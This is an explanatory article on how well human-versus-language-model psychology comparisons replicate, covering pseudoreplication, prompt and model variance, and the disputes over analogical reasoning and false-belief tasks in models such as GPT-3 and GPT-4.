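# How well psychology-style comparisons of humans and language models replicate

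## What replication and sample size mean when one participant is a model

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes a reply to the text it receives. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given these models tests that psychologists wrote for people, such as logic problems, stories about mistaken beliefs and personality questionnaires, and compared the results with human ones. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) proposed calling this practice "machine psychology", which is also the title of their paper. They argue for studying behaviour directly because users encounter a model through its behaviour, and because outsiders can run such experiments on commercial models whose inner workings companies keep private.

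The reasoning comes from experimental psychology. A researcher writes questions that respondents with a certain ability should answer differently from respondents without it. The expected answer may have another cause, so the design needs control conditions. A respondent who has the ability may also answer wrongly because of a slip or an awkward format. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance from competence, and Hagendorff and colleagues apply the distinction to models as well.

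Other researchers have disputed many of the published comparisons. The evidence often comes from one proprietary model (run by a company that can alter or withdraw it), one wording of the question and a fairly small group of people. To judge whether such a finding has held up, readers need to know what counts as repeating a study and how many independent observations a study of one model contains.

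### One study from start to finish

A hypothetical study of belief bias can serve as an example. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. Hagendorff and colleagues cite experiments in which models, like people, reasoned more accurately about believable situations than about unbelievable ones.

The researcher writes twenty items (an item is one question, story or problem in a test). Each is a short argument, such as "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers." That conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises. Ten of the conclusions are believable and ten are not, and five in each group follow from their premises. A respondent who attended only to logic would therefore accept five believable conclusions and five unbelievable ones.

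The next step is to write the prompt, the text sent to the model. It contains an instruction to decide whether each conclusion follows and to reply yes or no, followed by the twenty arguments. A program sends the prompt to one dated release of a model, called the model version, and stores the reply. Each such session is one run. The program makes 150 runs, each in a new session so that nothing carries over from one to the next. The replies differ because the software picks each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to use the company's programming interface, where they can fix the version and the settings. The public chat page may hide both and may add memory from earlier conversations.

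A scoring rule converts each reply into twenty yes-or-no answers and specifies how to treat refusals and garbled text. The score for a run is the percentage of believable conclusions accepted minus the percentage of unbelievable ones accepted. Answering by logic alone gives a score of zero. To get a human baseline, the researcher then recruits 150 adults online, gives them the same arguments and instruction, and scores them by the same rule.

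Suppose the model averages 23 points and the people 15, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. Dividing the 8-point difference between the means by the pooled standard deviation gives a Cohen's d of 0.4. With 150 runs and 150 people, a standard test gives a p-value below 0.001, which means that if the two true averages were equal, fewer than one such study in a thousand would show a gap at least this large. The researcher concludes that the model has a stronger belief bias than people do.

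The p-value alone is not enough to support that conclusion. The roses argument is old, and a model trained on text that contains it may reproduce the standard answer, a problem known as contamination. Lin also requires evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the same score stands for the same thing in humans and models, before anyone compares their averages. The researcher also chose a model, a prompt, a temperature, a rule for refusals and a statistical test. A full set of these choices is called a specification, and another careful researcher might have picked a different one.

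### Repeating a study and varying it

A direct replication is a new study that repeats the original materials and procedure to see whether the result recurs. For the belief study, a second team would use the same twenty arguments, prompt, scoring rule and model version, but run the model again and recruit new people. The new runs will almost certainly agree with the old ones, since the average for that prompt is already known to within about three points from 150 runs. They are mainly useful for finding errors in the code or the records, so the new people provide a harder test of the result.

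A team trying to replicate a study of a language model may find that the company has withdrawn the version tested. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the team can still run the same version. Otherwise they must use a successor and decide whether the result counts as a replication. Psychologists face the same decision in studies of people. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that no replication is exact. Their example is a 2009 study of American voters that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of the stimulus matter to the claim. Similarly, a researcher who reruns a test on a newer model assumes that the original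 claim applied to more than the old model.

A variation test changes the materials in ways that should not matter if the original interpretation is right. Lin (2027) opens *From Prompts to Constructs* with an example. In 2024, Takemoto reported that GPT models, given moral dilemmas, preferred to save more lives and to save humans over animals. Oh and Demberg then changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the preferences reversed. A settled preference for human lives should not depend on the labels. A direct replication with the original labels could have reproduced Takemoto's figures without revealing this dependence.

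### What psychologists found when they repeated their own studies

The concern with replication is older than language models. In 2011 a large group of psychologists began to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where they could get them. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported that 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, which by convention means a p-value below 0.05, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Small samples in the replications do not explain the drop, because the samples were large enough that about 89 replications should have been significant if the original effects had been real and of the reported size, and only 35 were.

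A larger project covering several fields appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It was part of a US-funded programme on research credibility that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The results held for 49.3% of the papers and 55.1% of the claims. The rate for psychology was similar, at 49.0% of 58 papers. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

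The two projects drew on different journals, years and selection methods, so the rise from 36% to 49% is not evidence that psychology improved. The rate also depends on how one defines success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria to their data and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

Selection explains part of the shrinkage. Both projects mostly or wholly repeated positive findings, and most published findings are positive. Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of the reported results in a subsample of 200 papers were significant. When journals favour results that pass a threshold, estimates inflated by chance are more likely to be published, and replications without that filter tend to find smaller effects. Researcher degrees of freedom, the defensible choices that researchers can adjust, knowingly or not, until a result appears, explain another part. A single failed replication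 settles little, because the original may have been a false positive, the replication may have missed a real effect, or an unnoticed difference between the two studies may have affected the result.

Preregistration was psychology's main answer to both the flexibility and the selective reporting. Researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis, with a date, before they collect the data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, traces the practice to clinical trials, which required registration long before psychologists adopted it. Researchers can still explore their data, but the dated plan lets a reader separate confirmatory results, which test a hypothesis fixed in advance, from exploratory ones, which suggest hypotheses to test later. Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than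 other studies. We would expect this if preregistration works, although researchers who preregister may also differ from those who don't in other ways.

In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan and the journal accepts the article before anyone knows the results. The author therefore does not need a significant result to get published, and the journal cannot select for one. The teams in the two large replication projects similarly had their protocols reviewed and registered before they collected data.

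Replication and preregistration don't fix a faulty measure. Tyner and colleagues note that an original study and its replication may share a confound, so their results can match and be misinterpreted in both. Preregistration also doesn't add evidence, since a study that preregisters 150 runs of one prompt still tests only one prompt.

### Why 150 runs are not 150 participants

The 150 people in the belief study differ in education, attention and habits of mind, so their scores vary. A statistician can use that variation to estimate how much the average would change with another 150 people from the same population. The model's 150 runs all use the same parameters, and they vary because of chance in the choice of words. The closest human equivalent would be one person who takes the test 150 times and forgets everything in between. Those results would give a very precise estimate of that person's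 average but no information about how much people differ from one another.

The runs can still be independent in a narrower sense. When each run is a fresh session with the same model and prompt, one reply does not influence the next, and the average of many replies is a sound estimate of what that model produces under that prompt. But treating the replies as independent members of a population is a mistake, known as pseudoreplication. Lin's review gives the example of a study that analyses 1,000 replies from one model as 1,000 participants and obtains a confidence interval that is far too narrow.

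Lin's workflow paper sets out three levels that help to avoid it. The unit of observation is a single response. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher independently samples or manipulates, such as the model in a comparison of models, the prompt in a study of wording, or the session in a test of one model's consistency. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws the conclusion. A researcher who queries each of ten models twenty times and averages each model's replies has 200 observations and ten units of analysis.

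If the researcher lowers the model's temperature to zero, the 150 replies become nearly identical, though hardware details can still cause small differences. The standard deviation of the runs falls towards zero and the test becomes more sensitive, but the researcher learns nothing more about models, wordings or arguments.

Cohen's d is also affected, because its denominator pools differences among people with chance variation between runs of one program. In the belief study, each group had a standard deviation of 20, so a gap of 8 points gave a d of 0.4. If the model's runs had a standard deviation of 2 instead, the same gap would give a d of about 0.56. A d from a human-versus-model study is therefore hard to compare with one from a study of two groups of people.

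### Five things a study can sample

A human-versus-model study draws on five kinds of unit, and the number of each limits a different claim.

| Unit | What differs from one to the next | Claim that depends on having enough of them |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Chance in the generation of text | This model version, given this prompt, averages about 23 on these items |
| Items | Content and difficulty | The result holds for arguments of this kind, beyond the twenty used |
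| Prompts | Wording, order and format of the instruction | The result does not depend on how the researcher phrased the task |
| Models | Training data, size, developer, version | The result holds for language models more widely |
| People | Background, ability, attention | The human average describes a stated population |

A researcher can treat any of these as fixed, which limits the claims to the ones used, or as a sample from a larger set. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 draws this distinction for test items, separating a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy across the wider set is more uncertain, and two models can differ significantly on the test's own questions but not on the wider set.

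A researcher who varies the prompt must decide which wordings count as the same question. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on scoring learners' English with language models, Kishore (2026) treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument, but accepts changes in the order of descriptions or the requested output format as variants of the same one.

If the units vary independently, the uncertainty of an estimated model score has a simple approximate form:

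Variance of the score = s²(models)/K + s²(prompts)/P + s²(items)/I + s²(runs)/N

Here s² is the variance that each source contributes, K is the number of models, P the number of prompts, I the number of items and N the total number of runs. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. If the researcher treats a source as fixed, its term drops out. The human average has its own variance, mainly the variance among people divided by the number of people, and the variance of a human-model difference is the sum of the human and model variances. When both groups answer the same items, an item that is hard for everyone lowers both scores, so that part of the item variance cancels in the difference.

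Extra runs reduce only the error from run-to-run variation. Adding items has a similar limit. In simulations reported in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), adding items made conventional 95% intervals miss the true value more often, because the intervals narrowed while the error from the choice of prompt and scoring model stayed the same size.

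The formula leaves out interactions, where one source of error changes the effect of another. Two models may have equal averages but fail on different items, or a prompt may help one model and hinder another. Messing's fuller equation has separate terms for these interactions, which can be large. In Kishore's worked example, which uses simulated data, the largest source of error was disagreement among models about which answers were better. Running one prompt on one model five times raised the reliability coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78, where 1 means no error. Four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

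How much each source of variance contributes depends on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a creativity test from psychology, asking them to think up uses for a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and ran each combination of model and prompt 100 times. For the originality of the ideas, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance, the prompt for 36%, the interaction of the two for 12% and run-to-run variation for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and run-to-run variation for 34%. Five of the ten prompts were deliberate strategies, such as telling the model to act as a highly creative person, so the 36% overstates the effect of rewording alone. Because the study used only one object, it could not measure variation among items.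 On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Messing found that items were the largest source of variance and that prompt wording accounted for under 3%.

### The same 150 runs, spent two ways

If we now treat the belief study's one model and twenty arguments as fixed, only prompts and runs contribute error. Suppose the average scores for equally reasonable prompts have a standard deviation of 10 points, and scores from repeated runs of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 20.

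With 150 runs of one prompt, the variance is 10²/1 + 20²/150, or about 102.7, and the standard error is about 10.1 points. A million runs of that prompt would only reduce the standard error to about 10 points. Splitting the original 150 runs evenly across ten prompts reduces the variance to 10²/10 + 20²/150, or about 12.7, and the standard error to about 3.6 points.

Survey statisticians get the same answer using a quantity called the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, gives the formula as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of observations in a cluster and ρ is the share of variance that members of a cluster have in common. Runs of the same prompt form a cluster, and here ρ is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2. For 150 runs of one prompt, the design effect is 30.8, so they carry about as much information as five runs that each used a new prompt.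 Doing 15 runs of each of ten prompts gives about as much information as 39 runs that each used a new prompt.

The researcher who used one prompt would not see the figure of 10.1, because those data don't show how much another wording would change the score. The usual software therefore leaves out the prompt term and reports a standard error of 1.6. Even a few prompts give only a rough estimate of that term. In Kishore's example, with four prompts, the upper end of the confidence interval for the prompt variance was about sixty times the lower end.

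The 8-point difference between the model and people can be retested using a standard error of 1.6 for the human average. If runs and people are the only sources of error, the difference is about 3.5 standard errors, which is why the p-value was below 0.001. Adding the error from using a single prompt wording reduces it to about 0.8 standard errors, so a change of wording could easily produce a difference this large. If the researcher had used ten prompts and still found 8 points, the difference would be about two standard errors, which is borderline.

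A small p-value from many runs supports the narrow claim that this model version, with this prompt, these items and these settings, has a different average from the population that supplied the human group. That can be useful to a company that plans to deploy exactly that configuration, for instance. The result does not extend to other wordings, arguments or models, or to the same product after an update. It also does not show that the difference is large, because with 15,000 runs of each of two models, a difference of half a point would pass the conventional threshold for significance.

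Adding a few more models is not enough to make the statistical tests reliable. Lin recommends treating results from fewer than five models as a description of those models, because the usual statistical corrections become unreliable with so few. *GYROval* reports a false-positive rate of 8 to 12% for a nominal 5% test, even with panels of 11 to 20 models.

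## Analogies: GPT-3 against 57 students, and the retests

In 2022, three researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) reported that GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, solved several kinds of analogy problem at least as well as undergraduates did. Within two years, another team had repeated much of the work and got almost the same scores from GPT-3. Critics had also found that the scores fell sharply when they made small changes to the problems, and the two sides disagree about why.

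### How letter-string analogies work

Most of the argument concerns a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the 1980s. If the string a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? In the example, only the last letter changes, moving forward one place in the alphabet. Doing the same to i j k l gives i j k m.

The answer i j k e also follows a rule, "replace the last letter with e", that fits the example equally well. Researchers score i j k m as correct because most people prefer it and because its rule concerns a relation between letters. The original study used six kinds of change: moving the last letter forward in the alphabet, moving the first letter back, adding the next letter, removing a repeated letter, replacing a letter that breaks the sequence, and sorting the letters.

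The puzzle gets harder when the new string differs in form from the example. Researchers call each such difference a generalisation. If the new string is i i j j k k l l, the solver has to treat each pair as one letter and answer i i j j k k m m. If it is 1 2 3 4, the answer is 1 2 3 5. A problem can combine up to three generalisations, such as doubled letters in reverse order with an x between the pairs. Generalisations test whether a solver can reinterpret an unfamiliar string so that the rule applies to it.

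### GPT-3 and the students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2023. On the letter-string analogies, 57 UCLA undergraduates answered 28 problems each for course credit. GPT-3 answered 300 problems for each number of generalisations from zero to three, at temperature zero.

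GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 2.31. If the students had solved half the problems, GPT-3 would have solved about 64%. Its lead came mainly from problems with no generalisation. Both GPT-3 and the students did worse on problems with more generalisations, and their accuracies correlated at 0.7 across 41 problem subtypes.

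The study included three other tests. The first, digit matrices, imitates Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual pattern test that psychologists use to measure reasoning about new problems. The solver finds the missing number in a three-by-three grid. If the rows are 3 5 7, then 1 3 5, then 5 7 and a blank, the answer is 9. GPT-3 beat 40 students on these, both when it wrote an answer and when it chose one from a list. It also matched or beat people on three of four published sets of verbal analogies. In the last test, the solver chose which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third, and 54 students clearly outperformed the model.

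Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 "appears to display an emergent ability to reason by analogy". They argued that it could not have memorised the digit matrices, because they had invented them for the study. They also reported that its letter-string scores dropped when they removed the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern" or wrote the problem as an ordinary sentence, but stayed within one standard deviation of the students' average. When GPT-3 read a story about moving jewels between bottles and then had to plan how to move gumballs between bowls, it mostly proposed contraptions that could not work. Webb and colleagues attributed this to poor physical reasoning, since the model could match the parts of the two situations correctly. They did not use statistical methods to set their sample sizes in advance, and they describe no preregistration.

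### A scrambled alphabet

The first systematic challenge was Hodel and West's *Response*, which appeared in August 2023 and was revised in 2024. They objected that websites discuss letter-string puzzles, so GPT-3 might have learned from similar ones during training. They therefore put the alphabet in a random order, printed above each problem, and used steps of two letters where the original had used one.

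Their alphabet begins x y l k w b f z. Suppose x y l k changes to x y l b, and the solver has to change y l k w in the same way. In the example, the last letter moves two places, from k past w to b. Moving w two places leads past b to f, so the answer is y l k f. The reasoning is the same as in the ordinary puzzle, but a solver can't rely on knowing the alphabet by heart.

On these problems GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. It kept roughly its original accuracy only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, neither of which requires finding a letter that is missing from the string. The original study's first author had expected people to struggle with the altered problems too. Hodel and West then tested 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington, who were about as accurate on them as on the ordinary alphabet. Hodel and West report no preregistration for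 either the GPT-3 test or the human test.

Hodel and West also questioned using human averages as a standard. Adults would probably outscore children on these puzzles, but that wouldn't mean children can't reason by analogy. On this view, the students in their own study were there mainly to show that the altered problems were still reasonable.

### Repeating the study before changing it

Hodel and West could not rule out an unnoticed difference between their procedure and the original. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) addressed this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by starting with a direct replication. This study was larger than the one on letter strings they had published earlier that year, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They tested text-davinci-003 again, added the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and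 GPT-4, and recruited 263 people online for the letter strings. They do not mention preregistration.

GPT-3's scores on the original letter strings were close to the published ones at every level. The newer GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored slightly lower. The human results changed more. The online participants did about as well as the UCLA students on problems with generalisations, but better on those without. GPT-3's lead had come mainly from these simplest problems, so the claim that it surpassed people depended partly on which people the researchers had tested. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that the procedure or the pool of participants explains the change. They paid their participants and accepted only those with a perfect approval record on the recruitment site.

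De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) later ran a replication that gave the problems to a different model, the open-weight Mixtral-8x7B. Their paper, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, has the same main title as the original. The effects for digit matrices and stories were statistically significant and in the same direction as before. On letter strings, the model did not score above the human baseline.

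The repeated scores show that the original measurements were sound, but not how GPT-3 reached its answers. A model that had learned to continue familiar letter patterns could score as well on the ordinary alphabet as one that worked out the relation. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), which uses the digit matrices as its running example, likewise accepts that models choose the correct answers and examines how that performance relates to human reasoning. A variation test can help distinguish continuing a familiar pattern from working out the relation.

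### Which changes lowered the scores

Lewis and Mitchell tested variations of three kinds of analogy problem. For the letter strings, they used 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols such as punctuation marks. In the digit matrices, they moved the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random cell, or replaced the digits with symbols. In the story test, they swapped the order of the two answers and, separately, rewrote the correct story so that its sentences no longer paralleled those of the first story. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

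| Test | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, no generalisation | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| Letter strings, one generalisation | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Letter strings, two generalisations | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Letter strings, three generalisations | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |
| Digit matrices, original | 71.5 | – | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Digit matrices, blank moved | 77.1 | – | 48.0 | 47.7 |
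| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70.4 | – | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| Stories, correct answer first | 78 | – | – | 100 |
| Stories, correct answer second | 78 | – | – | 72 |
| Stories, both orders together | 78 | – | – | 86 |
| Stories, correct answer paraphrased | 70 | – | – | 72 |

The letter-string rows average over the ordinary and altered alphabets, so they understate what each model could do with the alphabet in its usual order. On problems with no generalisation, people scored about the same on every alphabet, while the models did worse with altered alphabets and worst with symbols. With one generalisation, people's accuracy also fell substantially with symbols. With three, people and models did poorly on every alphabet. The evidence for a human advantage with new alphabets therefore comes mostly from the easy problems. The 33.3% for GPT-3 excludes symbol alphabets because OpenAI had withdrawn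 the model before Lewis and Mitchell could test it on them.

In the matrices, replacing digits with symbols barely changed accuracy for people or models. Moving the blank lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 33 points but did not lower people's. GPT-4 could apparently read the format, since it had correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a sample matrix. It may do better when the blank comes last because the answer is then also the natural continuation of the text, which is what a language model learns to produce. Lewis and Mitchell did not test this explanation.

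The evidence from the stories is more limited. GPT-4 chose correctly for all 18 stories when the right answer came first and for 13 when it came second. The original study's data showed the same five-story gap, 16 against 11. The order effect therefore appeared twice, but with the same 18 stories. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 14 points and people's by 8, a difference that Lewis and Mitchell considered too uncertain to interpret with so few stories. Even on the paraphrased stories, GPT-4 was about as accurate as people.

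### The reply: trouble with counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (April 2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to Hodel and West and to Lewis and Mitchell's first paper. They accepted that the models failed on scrambled alphabets but proposed a different cause. They argued that solving these problems requires working out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models are known to count badly, so a model might fail even if it understands analogies. They had earlier given the same kind of explanation for the gumball failure.

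To test this, the researchers used a January 2024 version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to use code, it typically wrote a short program that looked up each letter's position, found for instance that the last letter had moved from position 15 to 17, and applied the same step to the new string. In the preprint, it solved 40 of 60 problems with one-letter steps and 30 of 60 with two-letter steps. The researchers also tested 196 people recruited online, in two groups, and found no significant difference between them and the model.

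The published version of the reply (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) added controls. GPT-4 without the code tool scored 21.7%, and the version with the tool scored 22.5% when told not to run code, so the improvement came from running code. Asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning helped somewhat, but it still scored well below people. It was right only 10.8% of the time when asked how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, for distances of up to two places.

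The model matches human performance less closely than the phrase "human level" suggests. With 120 problems, the margin of error on the model's accuracy is about nine percentage points either way, and finding no significant difference does not show that the model and humans perform equally well. The researchers set the temperature to 1 for the version with code and to 0 for the one without. They also regenerated the model's response whenever it declined to answer. Neither version of the reply mentions preregistration.

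The human results also disagree with earlier ones. People in this study averaged 51.5% on two-letter steps, which they found much harder than one-letter steps. Hodel and West's students had shown no such difficulty. Practice may be part of the reason, because Hodel and West's example used the scrambled alphabet, whereas Webb and colleagues' example used an ordinary one.

### What each explanation predicts

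Hodel and West think the models depend on similarity to their training text, as do Lewis and Mitchell. If so, accuracy should fall as problems become less like that text. If Webb and colleagues' explanation is right, accuracy should fall only on problems that require keeping track of positions. Models should also fail simple questions about position, and a tool that supplies the positions should restore their accuracy.

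Several results fit the counting explanation. The code tool helped a great deal. When GPT-4 had to extend a string by a two-letter step, it got nine of ten problems wrong because it assumed a one-letter step instead of using code to measure it. In Hodel and West's data, GPT-3 kept its accuracy on removing repeated letters, which requires no knowledge of the order of the letters. Unfamiliar symbols did not lower accuracy on the symbol matrices, which counts against a simple version of the similarity explanation.

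Other results are hard to explain by counting. Lewis and Mitchell point out that solving a one-step problem requires knowing only which letter comes next, not that b is the sixth letter. They had tested GPT-4 on this, and it always gave the right next letter in a scrambled alphabet and gave the right previous letter 97% of the time even when letters had moved. The 10.8% on distances doesn't contradict this, because naming the next item in a list is a different task from judging how far apart two items are. A solver needs both abilities, since it must work out the step from the example before applying it. But the counting explanation is more convincing for Hodel and West's two-letter steps than for Lewis and Mitchell's one-letter steps. It also doesn't cover the matrices with a moved blank, which involve no unfamiliar alphabet.

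A preregistered study found a similar result with other models. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) compared 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine and four models on simple letter-string analogies, first in Latin letters, then in Greek letters and finally in a list of keyboard symbols. Adults scored 88%, 91% and 89% on the three versions, and children scored 62%, 66% and 67%. GPT-4o fell from 85% to 63% and then 48%, and Claude 3.5 fell from 68% to 62% and then 46%. The main change from the registered plan was the choice of models, because newer ones had come out.

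GPT-4o did much better than the children on the ordinary alphabet but worse on the symbols. The children made many mistakes, but at the same rate in every alphabet. An average score on familiar material is therefore a poor measure of analogical reasoning.

Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models directly which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did well on this in all three alphabets, yet its accuracy on the analogies fell, so not knowing the order can't be the whole explanation for that model. Llama 3.1 did as the counting explanation predicts. It handled the order of Latin and Greek letters but not of symbols, and its analogy score fell from 79% and 74% with the letters to 27% with the symbols. All four models could apply a rule about repeating characters in any alphabet, but they struggled with rules that depend on order. The researchers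 limited the models to ten tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce, so none could write out its working.

Whether the code tool was a fair aid depends on the claim being tested. Webb and colleagues wanted to know whether the model could find and transfer a relation once it had help with a separate weakness. Psychologists make similar allowances for young children, such as reading a question aloud to a child who can't yet read. The model also chose to use the tool and wrote the program itself. But Lewis and Mitchell note that the program turns the puzzle into one about ordinary numbers, such as 5 6 7 8 changing to 5 6 7 9. A model that depends on familiar patterns would also benefit from that conversion. Webb and colleagues reply that people, too, solve unfamiliar problems by restating them in familiar terms. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means that success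 with the tool could reflect either an ability to transfer relations or a dependence on familiar patterns.

GPT-4 with a code tool solved these puzzles about as often as people did unaided. Webb and colleagues agree that people don't need to write code to count letters, so the result doesn't show that the model reasons as people do. It also doesn't show that counting was GPT-3's problem, because they ran the experiment on GPT-4.

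### The same alphabet in 2026

Newer models have largely closed the gap in scores on this test. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models the scrambled-alphabet problems from the counting dispute. Each model answered 600 problems with one-letter steps and 600 with two-letter steps.

| Model | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
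|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

"Effort" is a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. At low effort, GPT-5.4 still scored 89.3% on one-letter steps. Long and colleagues describe no code tool in their set-up, so the best current models appear to solve these problems without the one GPT-4 needed. Any general claim that language models can't work with a reordered alphabet is out of date. Models also differ so much that a result from one, good or bad, is weak evidence about the others.

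The comparison with people is weaker. Long and colleagues tested no people and used the earlier human average of 51.5% on two-letter steps, which every model except GLM-5.3 reached. Hodel and West's results with students suggest that people might do considerably better with a relevant practice example. The problems all use one alphabet and have been online since at least 2024, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

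Some of the low scores may also reflect how the answers were marked. With two-letter steps, Qwen3.8-27B solved 3% and GLM-5.3 solved 7% of the problems that require replacing a letter that breaks the sequence. In 2024, GPT-4 with code gave the expected answer to none of the 20 problems of this kind, but Webb and colleagues read its answers and found that 16 followed another valid rule, such as putting the same letter in the same place as in the example. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the expected answer, so we can't tell from their figures whether a model failed to find a rule or found a different one.

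## False beliefs: from one withdrawn model to 41 open ones

Models differed so much on the analogy problems that one model's score was a poor guide to another's. Studies of false beliefs face the same difficulty. In 2022, one team tested a single OpenAI model, which the company later withdrew. In February 2026, the team addressed this difficulty by repeating the test on 41 models that anyone can download.

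Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe, know or want. The false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, tests one part of it, the ability to predict what someone with a false belief will do.

### One story in two versions

In one passage from the 2022 study, Sean puts the book he has been reading in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. Anna comes in, Sean goes to the kitchen for food, and Anna moves the book to the basket while he is out. Sean returns and wants to go on reading. The passage ends with the unfinished sentence "Sean thinks the book is in the", and the respondent supplies the next word. Sean did not see the move, so the correct answer is "box".

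In the true-belief version, Sean watches Anna move the book before he goes to the kitchen, so the correct answer is "basket". The book ends up in the basket in both versions. A respondent who always names its real location scores 50%, getting every true-belief version right and every false-belief version wrong. Without the true-belief version, a respondent who always named the old location would get a perfect score.

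Psychologists have criticised the false-belief task as too narrow, because it leaves out emotions and intentions, and as too broad, because solving it also takes other abilities, such as self-control.

### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's alterations

The best-known dispute about models and false beliefs began in early 2023 with Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, which reported that text-davinci-003, the model from the UCLA analogy study, solved 90% of 40 false-belief tasks. He compared this to seven-year-olds' performance. GPT-4 solved 95%.

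In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate, and the model completed the story that way. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) made the bag transparent. The model still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" as what Sam believed was inside. The figure was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average, just as a machine that answers a hundred easy multiplications but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably not learned to multiply.

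Ullman's evidence had weaknesses too. He tested no people and does not mention preregistration. He reports only some of the variations he tried, so his examples don't give a failure rate. He also had to correct one result. He first reported that, with the transparent bag, the model also gave the wrong answer to a second prompt, about what Sam loves eating. An extra space between two sentences apparently caused that answer. The model favoured "popcorn" by 58% to 36% with one space, but "chocolate" with two.

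Kosinski then revised his tasks and added true-belief controls. In the later version of his paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), a model solved a task only if it correctly answered all 16 prompts across eight versions of a story. The score of text-davinci-003 fell to 20%, and a June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. The strict rule may explain much of the fall, because a model that got 90% of the prompts right, with its errors scattered at random, would solve only about 19% of the tasks.

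Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, made a much wider comparison. They tested 1,907 people, about 50 for each test in the main battery, and ran each test in 15 separate sessions per model. On the standard false-belief test, people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight LLaMA2-70B all scored at or near the maximum. The researchers also gave 757 people altered versions of the test, like Ullman's. The GPT models did poorly on these, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. The human failures weaken the assumption that the changes are trivial for anyone who can reason about beliefs.

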